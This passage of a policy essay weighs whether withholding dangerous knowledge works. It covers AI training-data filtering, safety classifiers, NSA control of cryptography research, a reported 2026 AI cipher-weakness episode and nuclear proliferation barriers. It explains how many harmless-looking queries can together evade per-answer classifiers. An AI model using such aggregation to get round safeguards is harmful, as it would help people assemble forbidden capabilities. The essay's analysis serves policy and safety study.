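Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, did the equivalent for training data. They tried to stop models from learning medicine while leaving them able to learn biology. They either hid individual medical tokens or let the model read them without learning to predict them, rather than dropping whole documents. Hiding the tokens left their largest model, which had 1.8 billion weights, about as good at predicting medical text as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents was equivalent to cutting the computation only about thirtyfold. The filtered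 models scored at around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and they did not get noticeably worse at biology or other subjects. The effect also grew with model size, which is encouraging because the models that worry people are far larger.

Rathi and Radford also mention an older result that explains why fragments matter. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from English training documents that occasionally contained a few quoted words of French.

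It is hard to know how far these results would apply to nuclear weapons. Medicine is a broad field with its own vocabulary, and it may be easier to separate from biology than weapon design is from reactor physics. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains than on narrower behaviors, and that researchers do not yet fully understand how training data produce abilities. The information that remains Restricted Data is a narrow body of knowledge inside a broad one, and nobody in these experiments tried to remove something like that.

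Another method tries to confine the unwanted knowledge to particular weights during training, so that the developer can delete those weights afterwards. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports tests with Spanish and with biology from Wikipedia. One training run yields two models, a full one for trusted users and a restricted one for everyone else. The method would create the separable "secret" weights that an ordinary model lacks. But its designers expect that, as with other methods, the restricted model could still use the missing information if a user supplied it.

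All these methods also need someone to label examples. Biologists could build their labeled collections from published papers, but only people with clearances can say which published accounts of weapon design are accurate. A list of the accurate ones would provide the confirmation that the government's no-comment rule exists to prevent, and a filter needs more careful guarding as it follows the real secrets more precisely. A developer can avoid confirming anything by removing everything on the subject, right or wrong, but it then also loses the history, the arms control debates and the mistaken theories, unless it accepts a less complete filter.

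### Questions that no list contains

Even if a developer could correctly label and remove every document on weapon design, the model would still learn nuclear physics, engineering and programming, because power stations, hospitals and universities need models that know these subjects. A model that reasons well enough might use this knowledge and some public documents to work out a design it had never been trained on, as the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment did.

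The filtering experiments provide little evidence about this possibility. They used small models and mostly tested whether the models knew certain facts or could predict certain text. A small model usually cannot work out a fact it has never read, so removing the fact is nearly the same as removing the ability. For a stronger model the difference could be large. The developer could remove the physics as well, but that would repeat what Congress did in 1946 and ruin the model for most of the engineers and students who use it.

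A classifier handles this problem better because it checks what the conversation is about, regardless of whether the model remembered the answer or derived it. It cannot easily judge a result that emerges from many individually harmless conversations. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) argues on theoretical grounds that sorting answers one at a time into permitted and forbidden misses what they reveal together, and proposes measuring how much they add to a person's knowledge of a forbidden subject. The government made a legal version of this argument against *The Progressive*.

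Judging conversations together can help, as it did when Anthropic used a second step to recognize the false alarms about the Middle East. But to do this for everyone, a company would have to record what each user asks and look for patterns, even though nearly all users would have innocent reasons. Over a semester, a nuclear engineering student might ask about many of the same things as someone working toward a weapon. A reviewer could not tell the two apart from a list of topics, and even with the whole record would have to guess what the questions were for.

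## Whether withholding works when others can find the same result: cryptography

Even a perfect filter would control only what one company's models output. If another laboratory can find the same result, withholding it does little more than delay its release, as the Columbia physicists learned when Joliot published in 1939. Cryptography gives some idea of how long that delay lasts, because it is the other field in which the United States has tried to control private discoveries.

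A cipher scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Cryptographers design ciphers and also try to break them, and they trust a cipher only after many capable people have tried and failed to break it. Ciphers protect bank payments, private messages and most other internet traffic. The National Security Agency (NSA) reads foreign governments' messages for the American government and protects American ones.

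### Warnings to the academics

Until the 1970s the NSA had cryptography largely to itself, according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996). Then university researchers made several major advances. The best known was public-key cryptography, which works like a mailbox with two combinations. The owner tells everyone the combination for putting letters in, but keeps the one for taking them out secret.

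The NSA worried that foreign governments might learn their ciphers were weak and switch to ones it could not read. It also worried that academics might publish principles that American equipment relied on, which would help a foreign power break that equipment.

In April 1977 two NSA officials visited the National Science Foundation (NSF), which paid for much university research. They suggested that a presidential directive gave their agency control over all work on cryptography. NSF staff had looked into this two years earlier and learned that no such directive covered research. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, the visitors then remarked that they would have to get a law passed.

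A few months later Joseph Meyer, a member of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, wrote to its headquarters warning that several cryptography papers at a coming symposium might expose their authors and the institute to prosecution under the arms export law. The letter gave only a home address, but Meyer worked for the NSA (Wallerstein, 1982, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*). The symposium went ahead, with professors presenting some of their graduate students' papers so that the universities would stand behind them legally. The government took no action, and a Senate committee later found that Meyer had written on personal initiative.

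In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin's Milwaukee campus applied for a patent on an encryption device that George Davida, a computer scientist there, had invented. Six months later the Patent Office issued a secrecy order, telling Davida that disclosing the device's principles to anyone except federal agents could bring two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. It gave no reason and no end date. A group of inventors in Seattle, led by Carl Nicolai, received a similar order for a cheap device that scrambled voices. Both cases caused an outcry, and the government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and the Nicolai group's in October.

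Admiral Bobby Inman, who directed the NSA, called the Davida order a bureaucratic error because the material had already appeared in print. He defended the order on the scrambler. His reviewers had disagreed about it, and he had approved it himself because he thought the agency should "err on the side of national security" when uncertain.

The larger problem was that a secrecy order can apply only to people who seek a patent. Inman said that if Davida had published in an academic journal instead, the question of an order would never have come up. The government itself kept important inventions out of the patent system. In 1937 an Army board decided that two by the cryptologist William Friedman were too important for any patent application, even a secret one.

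### A request for controls like the nuclear ones

In October 1978 Inman gave the journal *Science* the first press interview by any NSA director. He indicated that the agency would like authority similar to the Atomic Energy Commission's former authority over nuclear information. In a speech the following January he said that, to his knowledge, nothing limited the publication of private cryptographic work inside the United States.

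The system he outlined was much narrower than the Atomic Energy Act. It would cover only a "central core of critical cryptologic information" that was likely to have a discernible effect on national security. The government would carry the burden of proof, need a judge's approval, and promptly compensate anyone who lost money. The nuclear law instead restricts "all data concerning" its subject unless officials release it.

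The NSA did not get the law it wanted, which the Encryption Compendium attributes to the policy aims of Congress and the Carter administration. The Justice Department had also advised the White House in May 1978 that the existing arms export rules were unconstitutional where they restrained the disclosure of ideas that private scientists had developed. The department thought review before publication might be lawful if it had precise guidelines and enough safeguards. Inman disagreed with the opinion and told Congress that people hire lawyers to support positions they have already taken.

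The House Committee on Government Operations found "no shred of evidence" that private ideas in cryptography were born classified. But it warned that if Congress did nothing, they might acquire that status through regulation or agreement, without a statute.

Research funding was one such route. In August 1980 the NSF told Leonard Adleman, a computer scientist, that it would not fund parts of his proposed project. The NSA wanted to fund them itself. Adleman said he would not accept the NSA's money in that climate, and wondered whether it would cut off his funding if it wanted to classify the work and he refused. The NSF approved the grant that December, on condition that Adleman report any result that might need classifying and withhold it for up to 60 days of review. The White House eventually decided that both agencies would continue to fund cryptography research.

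### The voluntary review

Meanwhile the American Council on Education, an association of universities, had set up a Public Cryptography Study Group to look for a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel, Daniel Schwartz. Schwartz asked the others to accept provisionally that publishing research could endanger the country. They would have to take this on faith, because the evidence was secret and none of them sought a clearance.

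The House committee's report gives a good reason for caution about such requests. During the Pentagon Papers case in 1971, the government told Judge David Bazelon that it had one example of harm too sensitive for even a closed courtroom. A courier brought it to the judge's chambers in a briefcase shackled to his wrist. It was a message from the NSA's director containing a decoded North Vietnamese order, and officials said that printing it would cost American lives. George Wilson, the Pentagon correspondent of *The Washington Post*, thought he recognized the text and found it in a published volume of Senate hearings he had with him.

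The Study Group voted seven to one to consider some system of prior restraint, while reserving judgment on whether it wanted one. It rejected compulsory review, partly because it could not assess the need for secrecy. It recommended instead that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would reply promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a five-member committee, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors who took part would not have to comply with the agency or the committee.

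Davida, who was a member, wrote the only dissent. He thought basic research was too hard to separate from practical knowledge, and that a voluntary system could be the first step toward a compulsory one. He had already told the House committee that small, cheap processors could turn "almost abstract ideas into machines overnight." Nuclear physics is different, because an idea there cannot become a weapon without material that few countries can produce. Landau, in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, compared the agreement to the physicists' loss of freedom at Los Alamos and noted that mathematicians had until then escaped such restraint.

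By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers. It thought two of them had implications for national security, and it settled both cases to the satisfaction of everyone involved. In 1996 the National Research Council found that the review system was still running. The NSA had asked for only a few changes, and the system didn't seem to have discouraged academic work for long.

The academics' fears did not come true, at least in the first fifteen years. According to Wallerstein, the system was manageable because the field had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and they published fewer than a hundred papers a year. The reviewing agency was also expert in cryptography and used it every day. Breit's committee on fission papers had similar advantages in 1940. The scientists still faced some pressure. According to The MacNeil-Lehrer Report's *Cryptography* (1982), Inman, by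 then deputy director of the CIA, warned them twice within a few months that the government might impose restraint if they did not practice it voluntarily.

The NSA's prepublication review of cryptography papers withheld almost nothing, so it provides little evidence about whether withheld results stay secret. The NSA knew how little the review withheld, and worried that a "blockbuster" paper, one reporting a radical breakthrough, would be published before the agency had finished reading it.

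Inman's own testimony in 1980 is better evidence. He told the House committee that none of the ideas academics had published so far was new, because the government or its collaborators had usually examined each of them some years before. If so, outsiders kept finding what the NSA already knew, and secrecy had gained the agency some years each time. Inman had reason to stress his agency's lead, and nobody without a clearance could check the claim. But he also conceded that academics and companies might catch up within the next decade.

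In the 1990s the government tried to limit strong encryption itself. As late as 1996, most products with keys longer than 40 bits were subject to the same export controls as weapons. (Each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys.) Officials also promoted the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but let law enforcement recover the key, and almost every written comment they received opposed it. Daniel Bernstein challenged the export rules in court, and the government gave up most of them by the end of the decade. That dispute was about who could use strong encryption, while the one that began in 2026 is about who may learn that an encryption method is weak.

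### What the AI companies found

On December 2, 2026, the NSA told operators of national security systems to switch immediately to post-quantum cryptography, newer ciphers designed to withstand future quantum computers, which could solve some of the mathematical problems that older ciphers depend on. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that eight technology companies backed the call the same day.

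Three days later two of the eight, OpenAI and Anthropic, explained part of the reason in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). They said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The flaws were in the underlying mathematics, so they had always been there. The companies said the weaknesses did not affect the American post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public. They said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

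They withheld their methods, the exact dates of the discoveries, and the names of the models and the affected ciphers. They had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They were also strengthening the safeguards on commercial and internal models to keep them from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

It is hard to judge from this how serious the weaknesses are. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) writes that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. The NSA had briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid but saw no immediate threat.

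Secrecy left people guessing in the meantime. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Zvi (2026) describes a period of rumors, some unfounded, that AI companies were withholding such discoveries, and objects to people who said that AI had "cracked" encryption. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply after the NSA's announcement.

According to the joint statement, two companies "separately" looked for flaws and both found some, which is its most important detail for judging whether withholding lasts. They have not said whether they found the same flaws. Even if they did not, a third laboratory with a comparable model has a fair chance of finding some too, and it now knows that the search is worthwhile.

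### The pause and the proposed rules

The discussions behind these announcements had been going on since the summer. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were progressing much faster than expected on the relevant mathematics. The administration asked them to pause. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the work.

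Reuters added details from two anonymous sources in a story Geo News ran as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). All three companies had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Google's work had nearly stopped in November, and one source said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied.

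The sources also said the NSA was considering three rules and had shared its proposals with AI companies. Under these rules, people in the industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, the NSA would be the first to see any significant finding in AI-backed code-breaking, and companies would have to limit commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in ciphers. Reuters could not determine whether the government meant these as formal requirements, how widely they would apply, or which agency would enforce them.

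| Measure | Where it stood on December 7, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Telling the government about the weaknesses | Done, according to the joint statement |
| Stronger safeguards on commercial and internal models | Under way, according to the joint statement |
| A pause in research at three companies | In force at the NSA's request, according to anonymous sources |
| Clearances for sensitive work | Reported proposal |
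| A first look for the NSA | Reported proposal |
| Government limits on commercial users | Reported proposal |

That day, Oreskovic (2026) still described the rules as possibilities in *The NSA looks to tighten its grip on AI companies and research*, and asked whether the enforcer would be a spy agency that the industry does not much trust.

If the government did impose them, they would be the nearest thing to a born secret rule outside nuclear energy. Reuters noted that officials often require clearances for private employees on sensitive government projects but have rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. One of its sources said that some foreign cryptographers might have their own work classified and then be forbidden to look at it. The Atomic Energy Act can have the same effect. AI companies, which employ foreign experts all over the world, would have to seek exemptions or limit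 the research to their American staff.

The pause resembles the government's request to the centrifuge companies in the 1960s, since in both cases nobody had to say what law required it. The House committee warned in 1980 that agreements could make cryptography born secret without any act of Congress, and that warning seems more relevant now than when it was written.

### The lattice papers

Anthropic treated another discovery differently. On November 30, 2026, it published four papers of results that an internal Claude model had found about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some of the main post-quantum ciphers use lattices, and breaking such a cipher means solving a puzzle about the grid. One paper described a new attack that would need a quantum computer, and the other three supported the security of some lattice systems. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography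 Incident Review Group, had concluded that the attack does not break the American standards, though it expected the attack to improve.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for helping to found the modern theory of cryptography, explained the attack's limits in a newspaper-style essay, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). The attack applies only to certain lattices with a special structure. It would need quantum computing resources "of astronomical proportions" to threaten systems now in use, and it gives no new help to someone with an ordinary computer.

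The two announcements came within days of each other, and many people confused them. Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, complained of scary headlines about the lattice result, which concerned a new generation of mathematical puzzles rather than those that protect today's payments. The companies stressed in their joint statement that the unpublished weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers.

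The same company published one AI discovery in full and kept another secret in the same season. The difference makes sense because nobody can yet use the lattice attack, while the other weaknesses are in ciphers that people already rely on everywhere. Engineers are still installing the ciphers that the lattice attack concerns, so they can allow for it when they choose key sizes. A rule based on subject matter, like the definition of Restricted Data, would have classed both discoveries as cryptanalysis and kept the harmless one secret, along with three papers that give people grounds for confidence in the new ciphers.

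### "A monopoly over math"

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks the government was right to take charge. On a podcast on December 6, he called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and encryption something of a special case because the government's interest in it is so strong. He said the government should decide how such work is done and "who sees what when", according to Geo News. A company has commercial reasons both to publish a striking result and to hide an embarrassing one, and it knows much less than the NSA about what foreign governments can already do. These are reasons to give the government authority, but they don't show that its rules will work.

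Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." He said the effort was doomed because foreign AI companies would do the research that American ones could not.

The available numbers are rough, but they mostly support Soghoian's view. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures were exact and applied to cryptography, the pause would already have used up about two thirds of the lead. They may not apply, because a general measure of a model's ability does not show when its developer will find a particular flaw. That also depends on how many people are looking, how much computing power they use and whether they know where to look, although one foreign laboratory is still enough to end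 the secret, as in 1939.

If China's best chance of getting the result soon is to steal it from an American company, pausing the research helps because it leaves no result to steal. Better security would also help, without stopping the research. The companies say they have done both to some degree, securing the findings and reportedly halting the work.

Goldwasser distinguishes between delaying disclosure and slowing discovery, which the NSA's proposals conflate. She supports responsible disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw first tells the people who can fix it and delays publication while they do so. She opposes slowing discovery because adversaries will keep looking and because cryptography owes its strength to decades of open research and independent attack. The essay discloses that she cofounded a company that sells encryption products, which gives her a commercial interest in public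 confidence in cryptography. Her argument does not depend on that interest, and it matches how the field has long worked.

OpenAI and Anthropic quoted her in their joint statement to support the point that slowing legitimate research will not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries. Both companies had reportedly stopped such research because the government asked them to, so they seem to be politely complaining about that request.

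### Why defenders have to know

Knowing how to break a cipher helps defenders as well as attackers, whereas a bomb design gives defenders almost nothing they can act on. A bank that learns its cipher is weak can replace it, and once everyone has done so, knowing how to break the old one loses most of its value. If the weakness stays secret forever, attackers who find it for themselves get the full benefit.

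Martin Hellman, who co-invented public-key cryptography at Stanford, argued in 1980 that the United States had the most to gain from strong public encryption because it was the most computerized country. He cited an estimate by the historian David Kahn that the NSA could read only about 4 percent of the messages it intercepted. He thought weak public ciphers helped the agency little and exposed American businesses to foreign spies and criminals.

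Defenders do not need to know the method of attack, however. A bank, for example, needs to know only that its cipher is unsafe and what to use instead. In December 2026, the government and the companies announced that a weakness existed and recommended the replacement, but kept the method to themselves. In nuclear matters, by contrast, the government's rule is not to confirm even that a published claim is true.

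The NSA had done something similar in the 1970s, when it suggested changes to an IBM cipher that became the federal Data Encryption Standard. According to the National Research Council, some of the changes appear to have strengthened the cipher against a form of attack that few outsiders then knew about. The agency thus protected the public without revealing the attack. But the final version also had a shorter key than IBM's original, 56 bits instead of 128, which clearly weakened it. Outsiders suspected a trapdoor, and they couldn't tell which changes were for their benefit because the NSA's explanation was secret.

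People who must change ciphers in 2027 have the same difficulty. The companies and the government have told them that the new standards rest on different mathematics and do not share the flaws. That is probably true, and public research on those standards gives independent reasons to trust them. But the outside cryptographers who would normally check whether the methods could be adapted to attack the new standards cannot do so, because the methods are unpublished.

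Withholding a method gives others time to replace the cipher, but replacement is slow, and someone else may find the method first. OpenAI and Anthropic had planned to finish moving their own systems several years from now, but have brought this forward to the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. That could still be almost seven months after their statement, more than twice the 90 days by which Chinese models are said to trail, and most organizations have fewer engineers to spare. Government equipment can last far longer. Wallerstein reports that in 1982 the NSA was designing codes and machines to stay in use through 2030, while some of its older encoding equipment dated from soon after the Second World War. Replacing a cipher also doesn't protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded and can decode later.

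These delays are the best argument for the early warning and for keeping the method secret for a limited time. The NSA deserves some credit for issuing its warning sooner than the companies expected, since an agency that reads other people's messages might have preferred to say nothing and use the flaw. But a rule giving the NSA the first look at every future discovery would let it choose each time whether to warn or stay silent, and the public would learn only of the cases where it warned.

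Safeguards on AI models have the same problem with ciphers as with viruses, because an engineer testing a cipher before a hospital installs it asks the same questions as a thief. If a filter blocks both, the engineer has to rely on older tools, while the thief can try a foreign model.

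## Whether missing knowledge is what stops an attacker

Someone who knows how to design a nuclear weapon still needs fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, whereas a thief who knows how to break a cipher needs little besides a computer. Governments have guarded fissile material and the equipment for making it for as long as they have guarded the designs, so the Restricted Data rule has never worked alone. Anyone who cites the nuclear record in favor of secrecy has to say how much of it is due to guards, inspectors and treaties.

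### Material as the second barrier

Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is the isotope that weapons need, and separating it takes specialized machines. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) calls getting enough enriched uranium or plutonium the most significant technological barrier to building a weapon. Shaw, Williams and colleagues wrote the paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organization that works to reduce nuclear dangers.

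The barrier is higher still for terrorists. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation considers it virtually impossible for a terrorist group to make its own fissile material, so the group would probably have to get it from a state. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism Threats* (2024) also concludes that material, not expertise, is the main obstacle to a crude bomb. It notes that plenty of information about such devices is public, though some of it may be wrong. Those possible errors slightly strengthen the case for the government's no-comment rule, which avoids confirming which information is accurate.

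Terrorists and governments have both acted as though nuclear material and expertise matter. Al Qaeda tried to steal material and recruit scientists. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States and Russia turned 500 metric tons of highly enriched uranium into reactor fuel, and American programs gave Soviet weapon scientists other work so that they would not sell their skills.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Lackner and Kara, 2025) says that a modern weapon is probably beyond any non-state group, but that such a group might manage to build a crude device from public information. If that is right, secrecy can no longer prevent the crudest kind of weapon, and only a lack of fissile material does.

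### States that built the bomb anyway

Secrecy did not keep determined states from building the bomb. The Soviet Union got American plans from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but it still had to build an entire nuclear industry. That took four years, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project, according to Dennis in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*. Britain built a bomb even after the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut off its American sources.

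Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, counted seventeen projects in which a country's top leaders had clearly committed to producing a bomb. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded by 2013, and they took about seventeen years.

If missing information had been the main obstacle, the later projects should have been quicker, since most of the original scientific secrets were public by then. Hymans blames bad management instead. Many later projects were in countries whose rulers overrode their scientists. Iraq, for example, spent about a billion dollars in the 1980s and produced no highly enriched uranium. Hymans doubts that treaties and export controls explain the slowdown, because it began in the 1970s and they were weak until the early 1990s.

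Seventeen cases are not many, and the early and late groups differed in more ways than how they were managed. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that countries will rush to build bombs once the secrets are public. Hymans also thinks openness can help prevent proliferation. Yugoslavia sent young scientists to Western laboratories while its president, Tito, was seeking a bomb. Many eventually left for jobs in the West, and some of those who kept working for Yugoslavia tried to restrain the program.

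The gas centrifuge is a more direct test of secrecy, because American officials classified work on it and persuaded four companies to stop their own research. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) concludes that nearly all states could now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or materials that exporters could control. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports Kemp's finding that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. Kemp said in MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technological barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s. Running a research program remains the hard part.

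Kemp's history counts against equipment controls as much as against secrecy. It also suggests that politics matters more than either, since most of the countries that could have gone on to build weapons, including Italy and Sweden, chose not to. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) similarly argues that civilian nuclear programs make a country more capable of building weapons, but lead to a bomb less often than people claim.

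### Skill that nobody wrote down

The best argument that knowledge still matters concerns tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and cannot fully write down, so nobody can get all of it by stealing documents. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, used the history of weapons programs and designers' recollections to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to designing nuclear weapons. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definition of the opposite, explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and therefore copy and send.

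MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if nuclear weapons designers stopped working and trained no successors, the weapons would in a limited sense be "uninvented", and anyone who wanted them later would have to partly reinvent them.

Dennis, writing in the CIA's journal, gives several examples. American laboratories needed about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapon designer, and even at the height of the Cold War the country had only about 50 people at that level. When the government opened its second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, the staff could read everything Los Alamos had written down, but their first two tests failed. The staff were also trying designs and materials that Los Alamos had not used, so inexperience was not the only reason. News reports say that in 1982 China gave Pakistan a bomb blueprint and enough enriched uranium for two weapons.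 Dennis thinks this hardly sped up Pakistan's program.

Written secrets can even slow a program down. Montgomery's *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* examines the centrifuge plans that A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer, stole from the European company Urenco and later sold abroad. The plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and they described a design that Urenco had already abandoned. Kemp estimates that Pakistan took six years to get its version working, while countries that developed a simpler machine themselves took two on average. Khan's customers inherited the same problems. They also used the same parts, which helped Western intelligence agencies trace the network. Libya bought a complete enrichment plant and a weapon design from Khan, but inspectors later found much of the equipment still in its packing crates.

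These cases don't show that a lack of skill is impossible to overcome. Pakistan built a bomb, and North Korea used one of Khan's better designs to enlarge its stockpile. Kemp's 14 countries evidently learned what they needed to know about centrifuges with few people and little money. Hymans would attribute Libya's failure to how its government worked. Dennis accepts that a lack of tacit knowledge is a "show slower" rather than a show stopper.

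Skills can also become easier to acquire. Dennis's example is PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine that does it.

Secrecy laws did little to cause the delays that came from missing skill. The Atomic Energy Act forbids people to communicate information, but tacit knowledge is hard to communicate whether or not the law allows it. If the American government had published every blueprint, foreign engineers would still have had to learn to build from them. The law contributed mainly by keeping people apart, as when it ended Britain's wartime partnership with Los Alamos. It also hid the record of what had already failed, which is why Judge Warren worried in 1979 that Morland's article might spare another country some dead ends. Withholding the graphite measurement in 1940 may have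 worked in a similar way.

Secrecy therefore probably caused some delay, but nobody has shown how much. The cases in which outsiders got hold of the plans suggest that having them saved less time than officials feared.

### Why the record can't settle the question

Ten countries have built nuclear weapons, and all but South Africa, which gave its weapons up, still have them. The National Academies knew of no terrorist group that had acquired a nuclear weapon. People who favor secrecy, treaties, or better guards at nuclear sites all cite this record.

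The record cannot show which of them is right, because governments used all these measures at once. No country has published its weapon designs while strictly guarding its uranium, or done the reverse. Montgomery adds that the barriers affect each other. An export ban, for instance, hinders a country more if it cannot make the parts itself, so researchers cannot simply assign each measure a share of the delay. Many governments also never wanted a bomb, so their lack of one is not evidence of how well any barrier works.

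The absence of terrorist bombs is even less informative, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of obtaining enough material and, while governments keep designs secret, an independent 1 in 2 chance of obtaining a workable design. Its chance of building a bomb is then 1 in 2,000. If governments published everything, the group would certainly have a design, and its chance would rise to 1 in 1,000.

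In this example, secrecy halves the risk, which is valuable when the harm is so great. But the chance of seeing no bomb in twenty such attempts is about 99 percent with secrecy and 98 percent without it, so someone who looked only at the record could not tell whether secrecy had helped.

### What nuclear experts expect from AI

In a series of workshops in 2025, nuclear specialists and AI developers discussed what AI might add. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry's safety body, organized the workshops with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), where Lackner works. The Forum's *Research Update* (2026) reports that the experts consistently named the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of a nuclear facility as the most severe outcomes. It calls access to high-quality material, "rather than hazardous nuclear knowledge", the main bottleneck. It therefore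 suggests that strengthening security at nuclear sites may be more useful than focusing on what AI models can do.

The organizers' choice of topics partly determined this result. They left out weapon design because discussing it would have required classified information, and asked instead about the security of materials and facilities. AI companies might also welcome the conclusion that the most urgent work is at sites they don't run. But the National Academies reached the same view about material without the companies' involvement, so it is probably sound.

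The workshops did identify a danger from AI, but it differs from the one the born secret rule addresses. Civilian nuclear operators publish a great deal about their facilities for regulators and the public. Few people could once have collected and understood it all, but a capable model can. This is the compilation problem again, applied to power station records. Lackner and Kara report that participants expected AI to help attackers mainly with choosing a target and planning, while an attack on the best-protected sites would probably still require physical access. Some participants were unsure how much the newest models add, because older software could also search large collections of documents.

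NTI's report, which draws on interviews with 32 experts, raises a more serious problem for anyone who relies on material controls. Several of the experts feared that AI, combined with advanced manufacturing, could make it easier to enrich uranium in secret, though the report does not claim that the experts agreed. AI might help a program avoid dead ends, or make tacit knowledge more accessible by coaching people through work they would once have had to learn from a colleague. A small plant would be enough, because one weapon takes a small fraction of the enrichment work needed to fuel a power station for a year.

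If these experts are right, material and knowledge are not separate barriers, since a state that learns to enrich uranium can make its own material. Secrecy about enrichment would then also help keep material hard to get. But Kemp's history suggests that most states could already enrich uranium without AI. Montgomery expects new technologies, including AI, to have a small net effect, partly because inspectors can use them too. AI might help engineers develop centrifuge parts, and it might also help analysts find the building where the centrifuges run. The interviewees themselves stressed how hard it is to create and maintain a weapons program.

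Published tests of AI models reveal more about other fields than about nuclear weapons. *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's June 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks), gives biology and cybersecurity as examples of high-risk fields. Anthropic reports in a later card that version 5.1 of Fable and Mythos had the strongest overall hacking abilities of any model the company had released. Much of what the government's nuclear testers know is classified, and the Frontier Model Forum says this kind of secrecy makes it hard for companies to design good tests or decide what level of ability should worry them.

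### Four kinds of attack compared

The Frontier Model Forum contrasts nuclear security with biology and cybersecurity, which lack the same physical barriers. Code-breaking differs from nuclear security even more sharply.

| | What an attacker needs besides knowledge | How fast defenders can adapt | Whether an AI output is itself the harmful tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Fissile material, industrial equipment, skilled people | They can guard material better, but cannot make a known design harmless | No |
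| Biological weapons | Biological material, a laboratory, practical skill | Months or years for new vaccines and treatments | Usually not, because someone still has to do the laboratory work |
| Cyberattack | A computer and a way to reach the target | Hours to months for a fix, longer for neglected systems | Often, because the code can run as written |
| Code-breaking | Encrypted messages and sometimes great computing power | Months to years to replace a cipher; recorded messages stay exposed | Yes, if it is a working program; a method still needs someone to carry it out |

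Biology falls in the middle. Its materials and equipment have many ordinary uses, so governments cannot restrict them as tightly as plutonium. Practical skill therefore matters more as a barrier than it does for nuclear weapons, but machines can replace some of it, as they did with PCR. A model that explained why an experiment had failed might further reduce the skill needed, and a filter that blocks only written recipes would miss such explanations.

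In code-breaking, computing power is the closest equivalent to fissile material. The two AI companies that found weaknesses in widely used ciphers in 2026 reportedly thought that exploiting those weaknesses would take a lot of computing power. But powerful computers have many legitimate buyers, and inspectors don't monitor them the way they monitor enrichment plants. Hacking often takes much less computing power than code-breaking.

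In the invented example, a group had a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the material, and keeping the design secret cut its chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. If an attack needs no special material, the same secrecy cuts the chance from certainty to one half, a reduction a thousand times as large. Withholding therefore matters most for software attacks and code-breaking, and least for nuclear weapons, the field where the born secret rule originated.

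But the lack of a material barrier also makes secrets easier to discover independently. To test an idea about enrichment, a laboratory has to build something, which takes time and may attract attention. A team looking for a flaw in software or a cipher can test its ideas on computers it already owns, and a capable AI model can try thousands of ideas. A secret is worth more in software and cryptography, but it probably won't last as long.

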